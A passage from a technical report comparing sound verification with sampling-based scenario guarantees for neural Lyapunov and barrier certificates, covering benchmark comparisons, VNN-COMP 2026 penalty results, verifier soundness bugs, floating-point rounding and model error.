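The method requires that each part be stable when the others are at rest, that few parts affect any one of them, and that the disturbances be weak compared with each part's own tendency to settle. Power grids and groups of vehicles can meet these conditions. A robot arm usually does not, because moving one joint accelerates the others. A single neural controller that reads the whole state also violates them, because it lets every part affect every other.

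The condition on the weights can fail even when the system is stable, because it treats all influence between parts as harmful, including influence that helps to steady them.

### How much the comparisons prove

The claim that Hyperlyve can handle five to ten state variables rests on a single family of systems, the epidemic model at different sizes, which has an unusually simple certificate. Yarbrough and colleagues ran 13 stability tests, and eight of them used this model, including every test with more than four state variables.

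The tools also had to prove different things. FOSSIL and Hyperlyve had to certify the whole of a given domain, whereas LyZNet and the two-stage method certify a region that they find themselves. All four leave out a neighbourhood of the resting point, but its radius ranges from one millionth for Hyperlyve to about 0.01 for LyZNet and 0.1 for the two-stage method. These differences mostly made Hyperlyve's task harder, so they don't explain its speed. However, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck had to verify ReLU certificates from Hyperlyve's own training loop, and α,β-CROWN might have done better with a certificate trained for its bounds.

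Failures are harder to compare than successes. The reported times are averages over only the runs that produced a valid certificate, so they exclude the one FOSSIL run in five that failed with six state variables and the one in five that failed with seven. LyZNet has no results for the epidemic model beyond four state variables because Yarbrough and colleagues stopped after it timed out there. The two-stage method has no results for that model because it cannot handle a domain with the resting point at its corner.

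A timeout can also reflect the settings more than the method. FOSSIL failed on the wider domain of the two-state polynomial system, but in 2020 Abate and colleagues had used an earlier version of the same approach to certify the system on a disc that contains all of that domain except its corners.

Akinwande and colleagues took more care over this problem. They checked the settings they used for competing tools against the tools' own competition entries, and reran CORA after finding that their settings had made its results look less precise. Even so, they had to convert three tools from continuous to discrete time, and they warn that a tool's performance in one may not carry over to the other.

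With these reservations, it is still fair to call sound verification "intractable in high dimensions" for a general nonlinear system with a neural controller. The largest such systems with a proof in these studies have six state variables. They are the planar drone (in its standard model), which has a Lyapunov certificate, and the cruise-control and attitude-control problems, whose proofs cover only a fixed number of steps. None of the tools tested on the 12-state quadrotor could verify it.

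However, the phrase is wrong as a general statement about dimension. For a stable linear system with no neural network, solving one matrix equation gives a quadratic certificate, and the computation grows only as n³. Weakly connected systems can be verified in parts, and the epidemic model needs little more than a list of inequalities. The braking system has only two state variables, yet more than a quarter of its cells are still undecided.

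## Experiments that compare sampled and sound certificates

Kong and colleagues built certificates for one family of systems using both sampling and a sound method. With a million random states, they obtained a certificate for a ten-dimensional system in about a minute and a half. The sound method took 32 hours in five dimensions, and they did not run it in ten.

### The same systems with bounds and with samples

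The task is to reach a goal set before entering an unsafe set, while random noise disturbs the state. If the certificate is valid, the probability of success is at least 1 − 1/L, where L is the certificate's minimum value on the unsafe set.

One test system is a pendulum with a neural controller. The others are versions of geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise on each coordinate is proportional to that coordinate. Kong and colleagues chose this model because they could add state variables without changing its structure.

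Their sound method, Hard-SAT, trains and verifies the certificate at the same time:

1. It splits the region into cells and computes sound bounds on the certificate and its expected rate of change in each cell.
2. It adds up the worst violations that these bounds allow and uses the total as the training loss.
3. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, splits cells that still fail, and merges neighbouring cells that pass comfortably.

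Once the loss reaches zero, the inequalities hold throughout every cell, so the certificate needs no further check.

For the sampled version, Kong and colleagues pretrain a network and then solve the linear program described earlier for its final layer, with β = 10⁻⁹. The last three columns of the table below are for a million samples.

| System | State variables | Cells, Hard-SAT | Time, Hard-SAT | Time, sampling | Neurons feeding the final layer | ε |
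|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 9,227 | 7 minutes | 30 seconds | 16 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Brownian motion | 2 | 607 | 14 seconds | 92 seconds | 64 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Brownian motion | 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes | 93 seconds | 64 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Brownian motion | 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes | 31 seconds | 16 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Brownian motion | 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours | 31 seconds | 16 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
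| Brownian motion | 10 | not run | not run | 94 seconds | 64 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

For Brownian motion in two dimensions, the proof took less time than the million samples. From two to five dimensions, however, the number of cells grew by a factor of about 560 and the proof time by a factor of about 8,200, or about 20 for each added dimension. Even if the time grew only tenfold with each added dimension, the proof for the ten-dimensional system would take about 360 years.

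Hard-SAT is still a clear advance on the method by Neustroev and colleagues that Kong and colleagues compared it with. That method trains a certificate first and verifies it afterwards. It needed 92,911 cells for the two-dimensional Brownian motion and ran out of memory at 434,186 cells in three dimensions. On the pendulum, though, it was about three times faster than Hard-SAT, despite using five times as many cells.

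### Why ε follows the size of the final layer

The two- and ten-dimensional systems have the same ε, and the five-dimensional system has a lower one. The last two columns of the table explain why. With 16 neurons feeding the final layer, the linear program chooses 16 weights, a bias and L, so d = 18. For a million samples and β = 10⁻⁹, the scenario theorem's binomial sum gives ε = 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. With 64 neurons, d = 66 and ε = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. These values match the reported ones exactly, and the calculation does not depend on n.

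Sampling time also depends mainly on this width. It was about 30 seconds for each system with 16 neurons and about 93 seconds for each with 64.

Optimizing the final layer was necessary. When Kong and colleagues kept the pretrained weights and optimized only L, the program had no solution for any of the systems. In each case at least one sampled state violated an inequality, so ordinary training had not produced a certificate that passed even the random test.

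### How fair the comparison is

The sound method, Hard-SAT, had the better hardware. It ran on a Ryzen 9 7950X processor with 128 GB of memory, while sampling used a single thread of an Intel Core i7 with 32 GB. The networks probably favoured Hard-SAT too, because Kong and colleagues used a narrower second hidden layer in four and five dimensions, which they note can speed up training. With equal networks, Hard-SAT's time would probably have grown even faster.

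The sampling times, by contrast, almost certainly leave out the pretraining. Kong and colleagues do not state whether they included it, but the times are nearly proportional to the number of samples. In five dimensions, 100,000 samples took 2.8 seconds and a million took 30.7. If both figures included a fixed pretraining time, the second should be less than ten times the first, but it is about eleven times. The sampled method therefore takes longer than the table suggests, although pretraining a network this small is unlikely to take anywhere near 32 hours.

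The two methods also had different targets. Hard-SAT stopped once it had proved a success probability of at least 95 percent, whereas the linear program maximized L and returned a success probability of 99.9994 percent in ten dimensions. The higher figure holds only if the inequalities are also true in the fraction ε of the state space that the sampling guarantee does not cover. The extra digits give little assurance because the certified chance of failure is 6 in a million, while the inequalities may be false at 130 in a million sampled states.

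With 100,000 samples, the same system had a success probability of 99.994 percent, which means that L was ten times smaller. This is also odd, because extra samples add constraints to the linear program, and added constraints cannot improve its optimum. Unless one of the figures is a misprint, the two runs must have differed in something besides the number of samples, such as the pretrained layers.

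The meaning of ε depends on how Kong and colleagues drew the states. They took 10 percent of the samples from the initial set, 10 percent from the goal, 10 percent from the unsafe set and the rest from elsewhere. This weighting is essential in ten dimensions because the initial set is only a twentieth as wide as the domain in each coordinate. It fills about 10⁻¹³ of the domain's volume, so a million uniform samples would almost certainly miss it. With the weighting, about 100,000 samples land there. If all the violations were in the initial set, they could cover up to 0.13 percent of it.

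Brownian motion is also an easy test, like the epidemic model in the Hyperlyve comparison, because the drift and the controller pull the state strongly towards the origin. In any number of dimensions, the squared distance from the origin shrinks at an expected rate of 2.96 times its current value.

Harder dynamics slow down the sound method. Kong and colleagues also used Hard-SAT to train a controller together with its certificate, for a target of 95 percent. A Lorenz system with three state variables took four hours and 68,502 cells. The XV-15, a tilt-rotor aircraft whose model also has three state variables, took 23 hours and 167,411 cells. There are no sampled results for either system.

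### A thousand trajectories against a guarantee for all states

*Data-driven certificate synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2026) compares two ways of using samples. Its own method fits a neural certificate to whole trajectories and computes ε from a compression set. The other method, from *Formal Verification of Unknown Discrete- and Continuous-Time Systems* (Nejati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2023), uses a Lipschitz constant to extend a scenario result to every state, much as Salamati and colleagues did for three rooms. The number of samples it needs therefore also grows exponentially with n.

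On a DC motor with two state variables, Rickard and colleagues needed 1,000 trajectories and 1.4 seconds of computation to obtain ε = 0.01 with 99 percent confidence. The Lipschitz-based method needed 257,149 samples and 307 seconds. Its result is stronger because it establishes, with the same confidence, that the motor is safe from every initial state.

The difference in sample counts is smaller than it looks, because a sample for the Lipschitz-based method is one state and its successor, whereas Rickard and colleagues count a whole run as one sample. If each run had 100 steps, as in their main benchmark, the 1,000 runs would contain 100,000 such pairs.

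For a system with four state variables, Rickard and colleagues obtained ε = 0.020 with 99.999 percent confidence from 1,000 trajectories. They calculate that the Lipschitz-based method would guarantee a confidence of only about 10⁻³⁰ even with 10¹⁹ samples, which is effectively no guarantee. The system is poorly suited to that method because one of its equations contains √|x₁|, whose slope grows without bound as x₁ approaches zero, so no Lipschitz constant exists on a domain that includes x₁ = 0. The exponential growth in the number of samples would be a serious problem with smoother equations too, but the figure of 10¹⁹ rests on an estimated constant.

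Neither method in this comparison is a sound verifier, because both conclusions hold only with a stated confidence. The four-state model comes from the paper on FOSSIL 2.0, a later version of the tool that trains and proves certificates from a system's equations. Running such a tool on the same problem would have shown how much computation a proof requires.

In continuous time, sampling trajectories no longer avoids the need for Lipschitz constants. A computer stores the state only at separate moments, and the certificate might fail between them. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) therefore tightens the inequality by an amount proportional to the longest gap between stored moments, calculated from Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and for the certificate's gradient. The number of samples still doesn't grow exponentially with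 dimension, because the constants only have to cover the time between stored moments on each trajectory, not the space between sampled states.

On a two-state jet engine model, Rickard and colleagues obtained ε = 0.015 from 1,000 trajectories in 367 seconds. The Lipschitz-based method again used 257,149 samples and took 5,123 seconds, but its guarantee covers every initial state. Both guarantees hold with 99 percent confidence.

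### When the risk bound is loose

The journal paper also reports tests in discrete time with 1,000 trajectories and β = 10⁻⁵. The table compares the learned certificates with direct tests, which check whether each run has the desired property. All the tests use the two-state system from the beginning of this report, except those on the eight-state system.

| Task | ε with a certificate | Time | ε from a direct test | Time |
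|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 0.026 | 4.6 hours | 0.018 | 2.5 seconds |
| Stay safe | 0.052 | 2.2 hours | 0.018 | 7 seconds |
| Reach a goal and stay safe | 0.037 | 5.6 hours | 0.018 | 7 seconds |
| Stay safe, eight state variables | 0.019 | 0.3 seconds | 0.018 | 2.3 seconds |
| Stay safe, with some runs unsafe | 0.388 | 5.0 hours | 0.042 | 3.2 seconds |

(The preprint cited earlier gave 0.044 for the second task.)

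The eight-state problem was by far the easiest. Its unsafe set is a small box in one corner of the domain, far from the initial set. In the formula that Rickard and colleagues use, ε = 0.019 corresponds to a compression set of only one or two trajectories. In the two-state safety problem, trajectories approach the unsafe set before turning away, so the algorithm needs many more rounds of discarding and retraining.

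For the last row, Rickard and colleagues enlarged the unsafe set until about 1.1 percent of runs entered it. No valid certificate exists for such a system, so a sound verifier would have to reject every candidate. Sampling can still measure the risk, but the bound of 38.8 percent is about 35 times the true rate. By the same formula, that bound corresponds to a compression set of about 300 of the 1,000 trajectories. The direct test gave a much closer bound of 4.2 percent.

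A safety certificate's conditions on the initial and unsafe sets do not involve the dynamics, so Rickard and colleagues check them at a dense set of points generated without running the system. They do not count these points in N, and ε does not cover violations between them. If the certificate were negative at an unsafe state that the points missed, a run could satisfy the sampled condition at every step and still enter the unsafe set.

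If these points form a regular grid, even ten per axis gives 100 million points for the eight-state system. For a small network in two dimensions, a sound verifier could instead prove these conditions without a model of the system.

### Testing the trajectories directly

Direct testing took a few seconds and gave a lower ε than the certificate in every row of the table. If r of the N runs violate the property, the scenario theorem's binomial sum with d = r + 1 gives ε.

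Rickard and colleagues use a cautious version of this formula that divides β by N. For 1,000 safe runs, this version gives 0.018 instead of the 0.011 mentioned at the start of this report. The division is unnecessary if the engineer fixes the property before drawing the runs, so the direct test is even better than the table shows. At the 99 percent confidence used for the DC motor, 1,000 safe runs would give ε = 0.0046, less than half the bound that came with the certificate.

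The certificate's bound is looser because the same runs are also used to train it. Rickard and colleagues find that the difference becomes marginal on their benchmark once N is large enough. But their results favour skipping the certificate if the goal is only to know how often a new run will fail.

The choice is less clear for the noisy systems that Kong and colleagues study. A million successful runs from random initial states would bound the average chance of failure at about 2 in 100,000, with β = 10⁻⁹. Failure could still be likely from a few initial states. Each simulation also has to end, although the task has no time limit. A valid certificate covers every initial state and unlimited time, but a sampled certificate is valid only if its inequalities also hold at the untested states.

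### Sampling only the noise

Combining the two approaches can avoid this problem when engineers know a system's equations but not the distribution of its noise. In *A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems*, Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues (2024) divide the state space into regions and use linear bound propagation to bound the dynamics throughout each one. They then draw random samples of the noise and use a scenario program that requires the certificate's inequality to hold for each sample at every state in each region.

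The violation level ε now bounds only the probability of a noise value for which the inequality fails at some state. Mathiesen and colleagues account for these noise values by capping the certificate at M and tightening the inequality by εM/(1 − ε). This is enough because noise values with total probability ε can add at most εM to the certificate's expected value at the next step. The resulting lower bound on the probability of staying safe holds with confidence 1 − β and leaves no part of the state space untested.

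The largest example is a car model with three state variables, two for position and one for heading. Mathiesen and colleagues divided each axis into ten segments, giving 1,000 regions. After 383 seconds, they had a guarantee, at β = 10⁻⁹, that the car stays safe for ten steps with probability at least 0.999.

This method needs small regions to give a strong guarantee. For a pendulum modelled by a neural network with one hidden layer, the guaranteed probability of staying safe was 0.344 with 120 regions, 0.756 with 240 and 0.995 with 480. The certificate is a separate linear function in each region, so each added region adds n + 1 decision variables. The car's certificate has 4,002 variables. Sampling the noise does not stop the number of regions from growing exponentially with the dimension of the state. With ten segments per axis, a ten-dimensional system would have 10 billion regions.

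### Safe sets for cars and drones

Researchers have also used scenario bounds to check neural networks that estimate which states are safe. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability assigns each state a value that is positive if some control can keep the system out of danger. Computing these values on a grid is impractical for systems with more than about five state variables, so DeepReach trains a network to approximate them. The network also provides a controller, but errors in the approximation can make unsafe states look safe.

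*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) corrects for these errors by raising the value a state needs to count as safe. It raises this threshold until no randomly sampled state above it is unsafe. A single unsafe sample with a high value can therefore remove a large part of the safe set.

Lin and Bansal (2023) relax this requirement in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. They choose a threshold, sample states above it, simulate the learned controller from each one and count the collisions. They then compute ε from the same binomial sum, without dividing β by N.

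Lin and Bansal's main example has three cars that must not collide. Each car has two position coordinates and a heading, which makes nine state variables in total. With no collisions in the sample, the safe set had a volume of 0.56 and ε was 0.001 percent. When they allowed some collisions, the volume rose to 0.81 and ε to 0.026 percent. They used β = 10⁻¹⁶, which requires about 3.7 million runs without a collision for the smaller set. For the larger set, the same number of runs can include up to about 700 collisions.

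The risk is 26 times higher with the larger set, and the collisions may all start from one small group of states. Whether the larger set is worth that added risk depends on the application.

Picking the best of many thresholds weakens the guarantee, but β is so small that even after 1,000 comparisons, the probability that any of the bounds is wrong is at most 10⁻¹³.

Lin and Bansal also prove that a common form of conformal prediction reduces to a scenario method. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to calibrate a set so that it contains a new sample with a chosen probability. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that such a set can still be far from the full set of reachable states. It may contain 99.97 percent of future runs while the rest end up far outside it.

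*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses sampled certificates to decide when to trust a learned controller in a simulated drone race with 12 state variables. One drone has to overtake another safely. The learned controller flies the overtaking drone when its state is in a certified region. Otherwise, a slower model-based controller steers it towards one. Smith and colleagues report a higher success rate with this method than with the baseline methods.

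Before the race, they compute a large certified region. They sample pairs of nearby initial states from the whole domain and record how far the two trajectories in each pair move apart. They include a state in this region if its simulated trajectory succeeds with enough margin to allow for that separation.

The resulting ε bounds the probability that a random state is both certified and unsafe. It does not directly bound the risk inside the certified region. If that region fills 1 percent of the domain, ε = 0.01 would allow every state in it to be unsafe. Limiting the risk inside it to 1 percent would require ε = 0.0001 and about 100 times as many samples. Lin and Bansal avoid this problem by sampling only from the set they want to certify.

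During the race, Smith and colleagues extend the certified region in the same way, by sampling starting states from a ball centred on the nearest point of the region's boundary. If any run fails, they shrink the ball to exclude its starting state and draw a new batch. They accept the ball once every run in a batch succeeds, and ε bounds the risk inside it.

Smith and colleagues leave a guarantee for the complete procedure to future work. Dividing β by the maximum number of batches would provide one, and the same correction works when an engineer retests a retrained certificate. For ten batches at β = 0.001, each batch would need to be about a third larger.

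## Errors found in sampled guarantees and in verified results

A certificate that passes a sound verifier can still be invalid, because the verifier's code may contain a bug or handle rounding incorrectly. A sampled guarantee can fail because the samples depend on one another, come from the wrong distribution or have already influenced the certificate. A wrong model of the system undermines both.

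### False proofs on networks with planted counterexamples

Verifiers are hard to test because on difficult problems nobody knows the right answer. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the first tool may be better than the others or it may have a bug. In VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every property in one benchmark, but those proofs were unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver.

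Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, avoided this difficulty by building networks whose flaws they knew. They trained 26 small classifiers, which had to give the same label to every input in a box around a chosen point. For some of these boxes, they picked an input near the edge and trained the network to mislabel it, while training it to correctly label any inputs that a gradient search found. They kept 206 counterexamples that much stronger searches, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, still missed.

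These counterexamples occupy tiny regions. In one network with 75 inputs, the nearest correctly labelled input differs from the counterexample by about 0.0007 in each coordinate, while the box extends 0.2 in each direction. A cube extending 0.0007 in each direction around the counterexample would fill about 10⁻¹⁸³ of the box. Random sampling would almost certainly miss it, so a sampled guarantee could be correct at any practical ε even though the property is false.

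Zhou and colleagues then ran four verifiers on the networks. Depending on its settings, α,β-CROWN wrongly verified 7 or 10 of the 206 false properties, and NeuralSAT wrongly verified 4 or 10. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou wrongly verified none, although neither could handle the two networks that contained 20 of the counterexamples.

The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools use to compute bounds. The code treated the windows in an average-pooling layer as sitting exactly side by side even when they did not. The library's developers fixed the bug after seeing the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in the tool's connection to an optimization program, but the exact cause remained unknown.

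Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence if they share code. Yarbrough and colleagues also use this library in Hyperlyve to bound how fast the certificate changes. The pooling bug could not have affected their certificates, which have no pooling layers, but another bug in the library could affect all three tools. A separate implementation is a better cross-check. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes one in C++, though it was written mainly to make bound propagation faster and easier to build into other tools.

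### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The table covers seven of the tools in the competition's main track.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Penalties |
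|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

A tool receives a penalty if it proves a false property or if it reports a violation without a valid counterexample. Only a false proof would lead an engineer to trust an invalid certificate. Many of Agate's penalties were probably for missing counterexamples. In a benchmark of 69 power-grid properties, α,β-CROWN proved 62, so at most seven could be false. Agate received 15 penalties there, so at least eight must have been for violations reported without a valid counterexample.

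The competition's cersyve benchmark consists of neural safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network includes the dynamics and the controller, and the verifier has to check the certificate's inequalities over the whole state space. Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN classified all 12 certificates correctly, six as valid and six as invalid. Of the other tools, nnenum received one penalty and Agate received six.

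The competition also included a version of SoundnessBench, on which NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that every property in the previous year's version was false. A developer could therefore treat any proof on that version as a probable bug. The 2026 version seems to also include true properties, since five tools each proved 14 of them.

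The organizers penalize a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so some false proofs may have gone unpenalized. They plan to explore using known answers where these exist. In earlier years, a counterexample could lie slightly outside the permitted inputs, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Now the input must satisfy its limits exactly. If the network's output misses the violation threshold by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

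### From error counts to the risk of one false proof

Vibecheck produced 1,947 proofs without a penalty. The benchmarks are not a random sample of the problems an engineer will face, because participants propose them and many concern image classifiers. A false proof could also go unnoticed if every tool missed a well-hidden counterexample. Without these two limitations, the formula for testing a fixed certificate would bound the probability of a false proof at 0.15 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Vibecheck is also new, and its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote much of it from instructions. Its record is good evidence that it works on problems like these, but little evidence about operations that no benchmark tests.

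A high penalty count can also be misleading. One text-classification benchmark accounts for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties and 54 of nnenum's 58, so a few bugs probably caused most of them. Such a bug affects only engineers whose networks use the faulty code, but it may give them a wrong answer every time. For example, with one of its settings, α,β-CROWN wrongly reported as proved all ten of the false properties on the two networks that triggered the pooling bug.

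Training a certificate in a loop with a verifier increases the risk of accepting an invalid one. If the verifier wrongly accepts one in a thousand invalid candidates, it has about a 2 percent chance of accepting at least one out of 20. The risk could be higher, because later candidates usually fail in smaller regions, where a numerical error is more likely to hide the violation.

### Rounding and the network that actually runs

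Computers round most numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) found that verifiers that ignore rounding errors can produce false proofs. It demonstrated this on an ordinary trained network and on networks designed for the purpose.

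A verifier can keep the exact value between its bounds by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Many fast tools skip this step. LeCates and Wu write that Luna's guarantees, like those of leading existing verifiers, hold "modulo floating-point rounding".

Even bounds that are rounded outward may not contain the deployed network's output. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish the network as a mathematical function from the program that runs on a particular device. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so the program can return slightly different outputs for the same input. Szász and colleagues prove that bounds can contain the exact output but not one that the device produces. Verifying with exact arithmetic would not help, because the device does not use it. They also built networks that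 behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave wrong bounds for the deployed versions.

Those networks were built to deceive, so they do not show how often rounding breaks an ordinary certificate. An engineer can protect an ordinary one by requiring a margin larger than the possible rounding error. In single precision, for example, adding 64 numbers whose absolute values total 10 gives an error of at most about 0.00004, in any order. Carrying such bounds through every layer gives a limit for the whole network, but this limit may be too large to be useful if the network is deep. It also holds only if the device never uses a lower precision than expected. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another option, since it allows firm limits on the rounding error.

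Random tests include the deployed device's rounding only when they run on that device, so a network designed to fail only there would pass tests run on a different computer.

Rounding also affects programs that list a network's linear regions. Yarbrough and colleagues report that an earlier tool, RPM, returns incorrect results for their Lyapunov networks because many region boundaries meet at the equilibrium. Hyperlyve can handle these intersections, but it discards any region too narrow to contain a ball of a preset radius, so it could miss a violation there. Its proof of soundness assumes that it finds every region.

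### What remains unproved near the resting point

Rounding, like the tolerance of SMT solvers, is a reason to leave a small neighbourhood of the resting point out of a proof. A Lyapunov function V and its rate of change are both zero at that point, so there is no margin to absorb an error.

As with the solver's tolerance, the shape of V affects how large this neighbourhood must be. An error of 10⁻⁷, roughly the spacing of single-precision numbers near 1, can exceed the decrease of the valid quadratic at distances up to about 0.002 from the resting point. For |x₁| + |x₂| in the quarter-turn example, the same error can exceed the decrease only within 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the resting point.

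This fits the range of radii in current tools, from 10⁻⁶ for Hyperlyve, which uses piecewise-linear functions, to a rescaled 0.1 for the two-stage method. Yarbrough and colleagues attribute their smaller radius to the slope of V being constant within each region, so they only have to bound the dynamics.

Inside the excluded neighbourhood, the system might circle the resting point forever or settle at a different point. It might also leave and return repeatedly, but in continuous time it cannot go far. For example, if V = x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂² and the excluded square extends h from the resting point in each direction, the largest value of V in the square is 3h². V decreases outside the square, so it cannot rise above 3h² after a trajectory leaves, and the trajectory stays within about 2.4h of the resting point. In discrete time, a single step could jump further, so the engineer must also bound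 where each state in the square goes next.

A separate local proof can often cover the excluded region around the resting point. Close to that point, a smooth system behaves almost like a linear one, for which a quadratic Lyapunov function is easy to find. Suppose that, at distance r from the resting point, this function decreases at a rate of at least 0.02r² for the linear system, and the nonlinear terms can increase it at a rate of at most 10r³. It then decreases whenever r is below 0.002. The local proof would therefore cover FOSSIL's excluded radius of 10⁻⁴ but not LyZNet's radius of 10⁻². LyZNet already combines its neural function with a quadratic one.

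For many machines, an unproved neighbourhood of radius 10⁻⁶ matters little because sensor noise moves the state by more than that, but a radius of 0.1 may matter a great deal. Barrier certificates do not need to exclude such a neighbourhood, since their inequalities can hold with a margin everywhere.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

Some verifiers output a proof that a much smaller program can check. An engineer then has to trust only the checker, which is short enough to review closely or verify formally.

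In the quarter-turn example, the verifier proved F > 0 on a box by splitting it at x₂ = 0. In the upper half, F = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the proof needs only two multipliers, 0.5 for x₁ ≥ 0.2 and 0.5 for x₂ ≥ 0. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results gives F ≥ 0.1. The checker repeats this arithmetic, does the same for the lower half, and confirms that the halves cover the whole box. If it uses exact fractions, rounding cannot affect the result.

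The checker still has to process every box, although it does not have to search for good splits or tight bounds. Hard-SAT, the sound method in the Brownian-motion comparison, divided the five-dimensional system into 342,208 cells. If each cell needed 1,000 multipliers of eight bytes, the proof would take up about 2.7 gigabytes. Exact fractions would take more space than floating-point numbers and slow the computation. The time and memory needed for checking grow with the number of boxes, which can be exponential in the state dimension n.

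Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing methods work only with particular verifiers, so they cannot expose bugs in most other tools. Checking a proof also does not catch mistakes in the formula it starts from, and a proof about the exact network does not cover rounding on the deployed device.

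A safeguard that takes less work is to test the verifier's bounds at sampled inputs. ACT, another competition entrant, runs the network at such inputs and checks that the outputs stay within its computed bounds, but it still received ten penalties. An engineer can also test a verified certificate at about 20,700 fresh random states. If a bug has hidden a violating region that each random state has a probability of 0.001 or more of landing in, the test will miss it at most about once in a billion attempts.

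### Repeated tests, dependent samples and changed distributions

Sampled guarantees have a similar weakness when engineers keep testing certificates until one passes. A fixed certificate must pass at 459 random states to establish with 99 percent confidence that its violation probability is at most ε = 0.01. Suppose an engineer tests 50 certificates, each with fresh samples, and all of them have a violation probability just above 0.01. Each has almost a 1 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 39 percent. Reporting only the successful test, with 99 percent confidence, would be badly misleading.

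Dividing β by the number of attempts, as before, requires 848 samples for each of the 50 tests. The number of attempts does not have to be fixed in advance. Giving attempt k a confidence parameter of 0.01/(k(k + 1)) keeps the total risk below 1 percent however long the search continues. The first test then needs 528 samples and the fiftieth needs 1,239.

Reusing the same samples is worse. If the engineer adds every violation to the training data and tests again on the same 459 states, a large enough network can eventually satisfy the inequalities at all of them. The last test provides no bound on the violation probability, and correcting for the number of attempts cannot fix this. The engineer needs new samples or a compression-set bound.

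Treating dependent samples as independent can make a guarantee look far stronger than it is. If the 100,000 states in a thousand 100-step runs were independent and all passed, ε would be 0.0002 at β = 10⁻⁹, but a thousand independent runs support only ε = 0.02. Suppose the certificate fails throughout 1 percent of runs and holds throughout the rest. The chance that all thousand sampled runs pass is about 4 in 100,000. If the 100,000 states were treated as independent, the calculated chance would be below 10⁻⁴³⁶.

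The guarantee weakens when the distribution of states in use differs from the one sampled, even if the system never leaves the sampled region. If no set of states becomes more than R times as likely, the violation probability is at most Rε. For example, if the samples are uniform over a box but the states in use are uniform over a smaller box inside it, half as wide in every coordinate, then R = 2ⁿ. With two state variables, a bound of 0.001 rises to 0.004. With ten, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information, because violations could fill the smaller box. Restoring the bound to 0.001 would take about 21 million samples instead of 20,700.

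A sound proof does not have this problem, because it holds for any distribution of states within the verified region. If the system leaves that region, neither method provides a guarantee.

### Wrong questions and wrong models

A verifier can also return a correct result for a property other than the intended one. Until 2026, VNN-COMP used a format for writing properties that had no precisely defined syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed slightly in what they accepted. The new version of the format has a formal grammar. A true result can also cover almost nothing. When Yarbrough and colleagues ran the two-stage method on the robot arm, two runs certified only a vanishingly small region around the resting point.

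The most serious error that both methods share is a wrong model of the system. In the first two-state example, the second equation is x₂(k+1) = 0.05x₁(k) + 0.95x₂(k). Suppose the real coefficient is 1 instead of 0.95, because the machine has less friction than the engineer believed. The real system then spirals outward, and its distance from the resting point doubles about every 555 steps. The valid quadratic V still shrinks by 4.75 percent at each step of the model, so a verifier will correctly prove that the model is stable, and a million simulated samples will contain no violations.

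A proof can allow for model error if the engineer knows how large the error might be. The verifier then has to show that V decreases for every next state within a given distance of the predicted one. By a rough calculation, the proof for the quadratic V can allow an error of about 0.007 in the coefficient, far less than the actual error of 0.05. If the engineer underestimates the error, the proof is still valid for the assumed limits but doesn't cover the real machine.

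Suppose a guarantee is based on simulated runs, and a run's success or failure differs between the simulator and the real system with probability η. The real system then fails with probability at most ε + η. More simulations reduce ε but not η. Showing that η is at most 0.001 at β = 10⁻⁹ would take about 20,700 real runs that all match the simulator. An engineer who could make that many could bound the real system's failure probability directly and would have little need for the simulator. Sampling the real system removes the simulator's error, but wear or repair may later change the system.

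A certificate can help detect a wrong model once the machine is running. In the example, one step from (0, 1) should reduce V from 1 to 0.9525. With the real coefficient, V rises to 1.0525.

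## What safety standards and regulators accept as evidence

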